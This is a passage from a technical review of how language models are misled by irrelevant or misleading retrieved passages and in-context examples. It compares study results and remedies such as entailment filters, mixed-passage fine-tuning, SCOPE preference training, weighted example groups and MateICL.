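In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing irrelevant passages. They turned several datasets into multiple-choice tests and gave Llama 3.1 8B ten retrieved documents per question. In another run, they added ten documents drawn at random from the same collection.

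| Task | No documents | Ten retrieved | Ten retrieved plus ten random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing Python functions (ODEX) | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| Matching descriptions to code changes (LCA) | 21% | 76% | 22% |
| Checking claims in conversations (DialFact) | 47% | 72% | 47% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model is less sensitive to irrelevant documents when it already knows a subject well. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that the random documents removed the benefit of the useful ones without overriding what the model knew. Retrieval had not improved the Python scores, so there was no benefit to remove. On the other two tasks, accuracy fell only to about where it stood without any documents.

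The size of the drop on code changes is also suspicious. Fusion, another version of the system, searches with several rewordings of the question. When Nguyen and colleagues raised its number of retrieved documents from 10 to 500, its accuracy on this task fell only from 82% to 68%, whereas ten random documents cut it to 22%. Fusion passes at most 4,000 tokens of retrieved text to the model. If the random documents came before some of the retrieved ones, they may have pushed the useful text out of the prompt, in which case the drop doesn't show that the model failed to ignore them.

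A separate test replaced the collection with health-care documents, so every retrieved document was irrelevant. Llama 3.1 8B still scored 87% on the Python task but fell from 43% to 34% on the conversation task, where guessing among three options gives 33%. The prompt in this test also showed how confident the model had been in each option, which may have affected the result. One of the conversation task's three options is "Not Enough Information", which is what a model should choose if it follows the prompt's instruction to use only the documents and they are all irrelevant.

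None of this isolates prior knowledge, because the studies compare questions or tasks that differ in many other ways.

### Which passages mislead most?

Amiraz and colleagues measured how misleading a single passage is. They gave a model a question and an irrelevant passage, and told it to answer from the passage or, if the passage had no answer, to reply "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect of a passage p on a question q is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

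DE(p) = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | q, p)

A model that answers correctly from memory also counts as distracted under this score, so Amiraz and colleagues use it mainly to compare passages for the same question. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, and used a separate model to exclude passages that contained or implied the right answer.

Irrelevant passages that ranked higher in the search were more distracting. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each passage together and reorders the results. A reranker brings more relevant passages to the top, but adding one also made the irrelevant passages among the top five more distracting. The irrelevant passages it ranks highly are those that most resemble answers, which also makes the language model more likely to rely on them.

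Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write misleading passages of four kinds. Some discussed a related topic, like the sentence about Lincoln's son. Others gave a wrong answer in a hypothetical setting, denied a wrong answer, or presented one as uncertain. On average, the uncertain statements were the most distracting and the related-topic passages the least.

One question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the prompt included a passage with this answer. A second passage described it as a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon3 3B, a small open model, answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". It answered correctly when the second passage was replaced with one that named two films that had used *other* songs by the same singer.

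Both of those passages contained film titles, so a candidate answer of the right type was not enough to mislead the model. The harmful passage linked its candidate answer to the song in the question. This may also explain why the related-topic passages were such weak distractors, since most of them probably offered no competing answer to the question. Amiraz and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

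They next put an irrelevant passage in the prompt beside one that contained the answer. They called irrelevant passages "weak" if their distracting effect was below 0.2 and "hard" if it was above 0.8.

| Results on Natural Questions | Accuracy with the answer passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
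| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon3 3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A single hard distractor lowered every model's score by at least 5.9 points, including the one with 70 billion parameters. Because the models ranked passages in much the same order, Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect is a property of the passage and depends little on the model. But the size of the effect varied between models. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* had an effect of 1.00 on Falcon3 3B and 0.04 on Llama 3.3 70B.

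A small share of hard distractors can cause most of the accuracy loss in a long prompt. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) replaced some of the random Wikipedia passages in a context with hard distractors while keeping its length fixed. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B scored 82.5% on Natural Questions with only random passages, 66.0% when a tenth of the distractors were hard, and 65.5% when four-fifths were. Length can't explain this drop because it didn't change. At 4,000 tokens, the drop was much smaller, from 88.5% to 83.0%. Accuracy in GSM-DC kept declining as distractors accumulated, but each added statement also lengthened the problem.

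Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, compared topical and random distractors in newer models, using whole documents. They asked 270 questions about 85 long documents, giving the models each question's source document alone or with two or four others. The topical distractors shared the source's subject but did not contain the answer. The random distractors were topical distractors taken from other questions, so both sets contained similar documents, each 10 to 40 pages long.

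| Accuracy | Source only | 2 topical | 2 random | 4 topical | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

For GPT-5 mini, topical documents lowered the score by about 3 points more than random ones with two distractors and 4 points more with four. These differences amount to only about 8 and 11 questions out of 270, but they are statistically significant when pooled (p = 0.016). Gemini's scores barely changed, and Grok did slightly better with two topical documents than with two random ones. Luo and colleagues ran each condition once and describe the result as directional.

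Matching the distractors by number of pages left the topical contexts about 11% longer in characters with two distractors and 6% longer with four. Text length probably doesn't fully explain GPT-5 mini's accuracy gap, because the gap was larger with four distractors, where the difference in length was smaller.

These losses are smaller than the 6 to 11 points that the open models lost from one hard passage, probably partly because Luo and colleagues chose documents for their topic, whereas Amiraz and colleagues chose passages that had already led the model to answer. A passage on the right topic is more likely to mislead, but most such passages may do little harm.

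### When the model declines to answer

Irrelevant passages can also lead a model to give no answer. Fasolino gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B three true but off-topic passages with each question. The prompt told the model to answer only from the context and to reply "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient. The model gave that kind of reply in all 147 trials, so it answered none of the questions correctly. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, the same model answered 83.7% correctly. That figure is rough because the trials covered only 37 different questions, all about well-known subjects.

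The model knew most of the answers but scored zero when given the passages, because it recognised that they did not contain the answer and then followed its instructions. It took nothing from the passages, so this is not over-trust, even though the score looks like an extreme case of it. A model that copies fails to recognise that the answer is missing. If the result is unwelcome, the remedy is to change the prompt.

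Abstaining would be a fault if the prompt allowed the model to fall back on its own knowledge. Fasolino's test can't show whether the model would still abstain in that case, because the runs without passages also used a different instruction. Finding out would require a run with the same off-topic passages and permission to ignore them.

Accuracy can't show whether a model copied from the passage or declined to answer as instructed, since both count as wrong. To measure copying, researchers have to check whether the answer uses material from the passage and whether it changes when the passage is removed. To measure how well the model follows instructions to decline, they have to keep the passages fixed, change the instruction, and count how often it declines.

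The distracting effect has the opposite problem. Under Fasolino's prompt, it would be close to zero for every off-topic passage, as if the passages were harmless, even though the model gave no correct answers. *MUDDLE* has a milder form of the accuracy problem. Its prompt also restricted the models to the documents and offered "Not answerable" as a reply, and its scoring counted refusals as errors. GPT-5 mini could therefore have lost points with topical documents because it took wrong answers from them, or because it failed to find the right document and refused.

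## How can a model learn to ignore examples that do not help?

A remedy for over-trust must let relevant context improve a model's answers while preventing irrelevant context from making them worse. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson et al., 2023) states these two conditions for retrieved passages. A model that ignores its context meets only the second condition.

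Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly without added context. The first ignores any context it is given, so it always scores 70. The second uses context with some judgement, scoring 95 when the context is helpful and 65 when it is misleading. A test with only misleading prompts ranks the first model higher, by 70 to 65. A test that also includes helpful prompts shows that ignoring context avoids a five-point loss on misleading prompts but misses a 25-point gain on helpful ones.

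### Dropping context that fails a test

The simplest remedy is to set a relevance threshold and ignore any context that falls below it. Yoran and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 13B on five question-answering benchmarks. The model answered each question twice, once with a retrieved passage and once without. A much smaller model then estimated the probability that the first answer follows from the passage. The system kept that answer if the probability was at least 0.5 and otherwise used the answer given without the passage.

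| Score | No passage | Top search result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

Even the top Google result lowered the score on two of the five benchmarks, and a random passage lowered it on all five. The filter prevented nearly all of this harm, but it also removed much of the benefit. On 2WikiMQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, the search result added 21 points without the filter and only seven with it.

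The filter was too strict. On 2WikiMQA, it assigned an entailment probability below one third to 83% of the answers based on top results, yet retrieval improved the average score on those questions too. Yoran and colleagues read 25 cases from each dataset in which the filter assigned a low probability but the passage had led to a correct answer. In about half, the passage did support the answer and the small model was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the answer was correct but didn't follow from the passage alone, probably because the answering model had combined the passage with its own knowledge. Both problems are worse on questions with several steps, because the filter rejects the whole answer if any step fails.

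The filter can also miss false passages, because it checks only whether the passage supports the answer, and a passage that states a falsehood supports the false answer. It should therefore work much better against irrelevant passages than against false ones.

### Why similarity makes a poor threshold

For labelled examples, the obvious approach is to set a threshold on the similarity between each example's input and the query. The system would drop every example below the threshold and answer zero-shot if none remained. This would have removed the lactose sentence from the Lithuanian prompt, but it would keep examples that resemble the query yet need different handling, such as the edited film reviews of Qiu and colleagues.

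*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics. The task is to find the length of one part of a right-angled triangle's longest side, which is divided by a perpendicular from the opposite corner. One example scored as highly similar to this query, but its solution used different steps, and the model tended to reuse those steps and reach a wrong answer. A less similar example with the right structure helped. Any similarity cutoff that kept the helpful example would also have kept the misleading one.

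*Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each of 20 demonstrations helped a robot complete a task. For putting a wine bottle on a rack, the demonstration that looked most similar to the test scenes ranked 19th in usefulness. For putting ketchup in a basket, the most similar demonstration ranked 18th, and the fourth most useful ranked 17th in similarity. These results show that similarity can be a very poor guide to usefulness, but not how often it is, because the ranks of single demonstrations are noisy and the paper uses these two tasks as illustrations.

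Similarity also has a more basic flaw, which is that it doesn't account for what the model already knows. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) criticizes standard retrieval for this, since it often picks examples that resemble the query but hardly affect the answer. A fixed similarity cutoff therefore can't be right for both a model that knows the task and one that doesn't.

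### Training on useful and useless passages

Yoran and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the model. For each training question, or each step of a longer one, they gave the model a passage picked at random from three options: the top search result, a low-ranked result, or a passage retrieved for a different question. The target answer was the same whichever passage the model got, so it had to learn when the passage was worth using. They used at most 1,000 questions per dataset, and each training run took no more than three and a half hours on one GPU.

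Fine-tuning on the task may raise the score even without passages, so we need to compare the result with that of a model fine-tuned on the same task without them.

| Score | Trained and tested without passages | Trained on top results only: top result / random passage | Trained on the mixture: top result / random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.1 | 46.3 / 31.4 | 45.7 / 33.8 |
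| 2WikiMQA | 42.2 | 66.7 / 37.5 | 66.9 / 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | 69.8 | 69.0 / 66.9 | 70.1 / 69.9 |

The model trained on the mixture meets both conditions fairly well. It gains as much from good passages as the model trained only on top results, and with random passages it scores within a point of the model given no passages. The model trained only on top results loses about three to five points with random passages. Malu and colleagues later found the same pattern with labelled examples.

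The same thing can happen within a single prompt, without any training. The untuned model's prompts contained a few worked questions. When these showed no passages, a random passage lowered the score on Natural Questions only slightly, from 29.6 to 28.2. When every worked question came with its best search result, a random passage lowered the score to 17.2. Showing the model only useful passages seems to have taught it to rely on whatever passage came next. It also lowered the score with good passages, from 41.0 to 39.0.

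The ability to ignore unhelpful passages transferred less well to new tasks. Yoran and colleagues trained another model on a mixture of two datasets and tested it on Fermi, which asks for rough numerical estimates. It scored 27.6 with random passages, compared with 29.3 for a model trained and tested without passages.

Stronger models may have less need for such training. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) compared four training strategies and found that the differences between them shrank as models became more capable. The paper attributes this to stronger models being better at telling right answers from wrong ones without special training. This explanation is plausible for passages that are plainly off topic, but less convincing for misleading ones, since hard distractors still hurt the largest model that Amiraz and colleagues tested.

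### Training on matched contexts

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, August 2026) introduced MIST, a benchmark that can detect a model that ignores all added context. MIST has 1,000 questions, 800 adapted from existing datasets and 200 newly written. Each question comes in four versions that differ only in the added context.

One question asks for the fuel cost of a round trip to a town 200 km away, in a car that uses 6 litres per 100 km, with fuel at $2 a litre. The first version is the question alone. The misleading version adds a statement that the official key gives 24, the cost of driving one way. In the correct version, the statement is that the key gives 48. In the irrelevant version, it is that the printed solutions leave this entry blank.

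Across 23 models, the misleading version lowered accuracy by 17.1 points on average. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 86.1%. Irrelevant context hardly affected most models, and GPT-5.5 scored 96.1% with it.

Sun and colleagues then trained two small models with a method they call SCOPE. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a separate pool of 5,000 questions and collect complete wrong responses that it gives to the misleading versions.
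2. Pair each wrong response, r⁻, with a correct one, r⁺. This is normally the model's own response without added context. If that response is unusable, the model tries again with a private hint, which never appears in the training prompts.
3. Attach the same pair to all four versions of the question.
4. Train the model to prefer r⁺ to r⁻ in every version.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs of better and worse responses. Let π(r) be the probability that the model in training gives to response r after a certain prompt, and let π₀(r) be the probability that the original model gave it. The loss for one pair is

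Δ = 0.1 × [ln(π(r⁺)/π₀(r⁺)) − ln(π(r⁻)/π₀(r⁻))]

loss = ln(1 + e^(−Δ))

Before training, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the correct response by 5 and lowers that of the wrong response by 15, Δ is 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. SCOPE averages this loss over the four versions with equal weight. The comparison method, misleading-only DPO, applies the same loss only to the misleading versions.

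| Accuracy | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% |
| With a warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Misleading-only DPO | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unchanged | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| With a warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% |
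| Misleading-only DPO | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

Misleading-only DPO does as well as SCOPE on misleading prompts, but it cut Llama's accuracy with *correct* context to 56.4%, 14.5 points below the model's own score with no context. This is worse than the broad distrust Sun and colleagues describe, because a model that ignored its context would score the same with and without it. This model seems to have learned to avoid whatever answer the context suggests, which works when the suggestion is wrong in every training example.

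SCOPE's balanced training does not necessarily penalise a model for discounting all context, although Sun and colleagues write that it does. All four versions favour the same correct response, so a model that ignored its context and always preferred that response would also achieve a low loss. The training does penalise always going against the context. The models also kept most of the benefit of correct context, which fell from 9.0 to 8.0 points for Llama and from 3.6 to 3.1 points for Qwen.

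The plain warning did surprisingly well. It told the models that external context may be unreliable and that they should solve the task independently if the two conflict. On misleading prompts, it came within about a point of SCOPE for both models, but it lowered scores with correct context by one to two points. Each trained model comes from a single run, so small differences between methods may not appear in repeated runs.

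The irrelevant versions are weak evidence about curing over-trust, because they did almost no harm to begin with. GSM-IC, a set of school maths problems with irrelevant facts added, is better evidence, and neither model saw it in training. SCOPE raised Llama's accuracy on 300 of these problems from 80.7% to 90.7%. Misleading-only DPO raised it to 90.0%, so the two methods again scored about the same on a test without helpful context.

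Training also can't teach a model to tell a right answer key from a wrong one for a problem it can't solve, so SCOPE mainly helps a model keep answers it could already produce. Irrelevant examples are easier to recognize, since a model can compare an example's input with the query without knowing the answer.

### Weighting groups of examples

Other methods leave the model's weights alone and change how it processes the prompt. Hong, van Krieken and colleagues (2025), in *Mixtures of In-Context Learners*, divide the examples into groups, run the model once with each group, and combine the predictions:

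ln p(y) = w₁ ln p₁(y) + w₂ ln p₂(y) + … + constant

Here pᵢ(y) is the probability of label y when the prompt contains only group i. The method learns the weights wᵢ from labelled data, and they can be negative. Suppose the model gives a tweet a 40% chance of being offensive when prompted with one group, and 90% when prompted with an unhelpful group. With weights of 0.5 each, the combined probability is 71%. With weights of 1 and −0.1, it is 35%, below the first group's 40%, because the unhelpful group's prediction now counts slightly against the tweet being offensive.

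Hong and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on detecting offensive tweets, using 30 examples, each in its own group. With ordinary prompting, replacing 70% of the examples with film reviews from a sentiment dataset lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 68.5%. With learned weights, the same change lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 80.2%. On average, the film reviews received slightly negative weights while the tweets received positive ones. When the researchers trained the method without negative weights, accuracy with the original examples fell to 76.1%.

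The most striking result came from a prompt with 29 offensive examples and one inoffensive one. Ordinary prompting scored 28.5%, and learned weights raised the score to 77.8%. About 30% of the test tweets are offensive, so under ordinary prompting the model was probably labeling nearly every tweet offensive.

Splitting up the examples lowers accuracy when they work better together. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 86.4% with ordinary prompting to 79.9% with 30 groups. *Divide, Reweight, and Conquer* (Huang, Huang and Huang) presents a related method that splits the examples into shorter prompts and reweights the outputs. In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, this method scored below ordinary prompting on all seven classification datasets.

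The method needs one model call per group, though the calls are short. If computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, and the examples and query are equally long, one prompt with 30 examples and the query takes 31² = 961 units. Splitting it into 30 prompts, each with one example and the query, takes 30 × 2² = 120 units. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide.

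Each group's weight is the same for every query, which is a bigger limitation for over-trust. The method can learn that film reviews are poor examples for a tweet classifier, but not that an example is useless for one query and excellent for another. The mixture also has no zero-shot prediction to fall back on when no group helps.

### Keeping attention on the query

*MateICL* (Ahmed, Wenbo and Liu, 2025) addresses the number of examples rather than their quality. Each attention head divides its attention between the examples and the query. If every word gets the same score and each of the k examples is as long as the query, the query receives 1/(k + 1) of the attention, or about 17% with five examples and 1% with a hundred.

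MateICL splits the examples into windows, each as long as the model can normally read. The windows can't attend to each other, but the query attends to all of them. MateICL then multiplies the attention weights on the query's own words by a factor and rescales all the weights to add up to one. The factor is 2 for up to three windows and grows slowly after that, reaching 5 for nine windows. In the case with a hundred examples, a factor of 5 would raise the query's share from 1% to nearly 5%.

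The original LLaMA 7B averaged 79.7% accuracy on seven classification datasets with one window of examples. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% with nine windows and no reweighting, and rose to 83.0% with MateICL. Newer models gained much less from the reweighting. Llama 3 8B improved from 84.9% to 86.3%, and Qwen2 7B from 86.0% to 86.3%.

Part of the large gain may come from repairing damage that the windows cause. Bertsch and colleagues saw no comparable drop when models built for long prompts read many examples in the ordinary way. Ahmed and colleagues chose the formula for b by trying values on classification tasks, which may slightly inflate the results.

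MateICL requires no training, but it needs access to the model's attention layers. All the examples in its experiments came from the same task as the query, so the results don't show whether it helps with irrelevant ones. It probably would help somewhat, because it reduces the influence of all examples. But it reduces the influence of a near-copy of the query as much as that of an unrelated sentence, so in this respect it resembles the model that ignores its context.

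### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Requirements | Extra work per query | Failure tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | None | Almost none | Misleading hints |
| Entailment filter | A small second model | A second answer and a check | Low-ranked and random passages |
| Fine-tuning on mixed passages | The model's weights, up to 1,000 questions with answers, a search system | None | Low-ranked and random passages |
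| SCOPE | The model's weights, several thousand questions in four versions | None | Misleading hints, irrelevant facts in maths problems |
| Weighted groups of examples | Output probabilities, labelled data for tuning | One short call per group | Examples from another task, false or one-sided labels |
| MateICL | Access to the attention layers | Reading the extra windows | Too many examples from the right task |

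Two other remedies, contrastive sampling and the pruning of copying neurons, also require the model's weights.

The tests differ too much to rank the remedies by their scores. The choice depends first on access to the model. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can add a warning or a filter. The filter makes most sense where retrieval rarely helps, because it then has few useful passages to discard. Mixed training is a better option for someone who can fine-tune, because it adds no computation per query and kept nearly all the benefit of good passages.

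Weighted groups suit a fixed set of examples in which some are bad for every query. Other examples, such as the lactose sentence, help with some queries but not others. For these, contrastive sampling has the most direct evidence of any remedy for labelled examples, because Malu and colleagues tested it with both close and distant examples.
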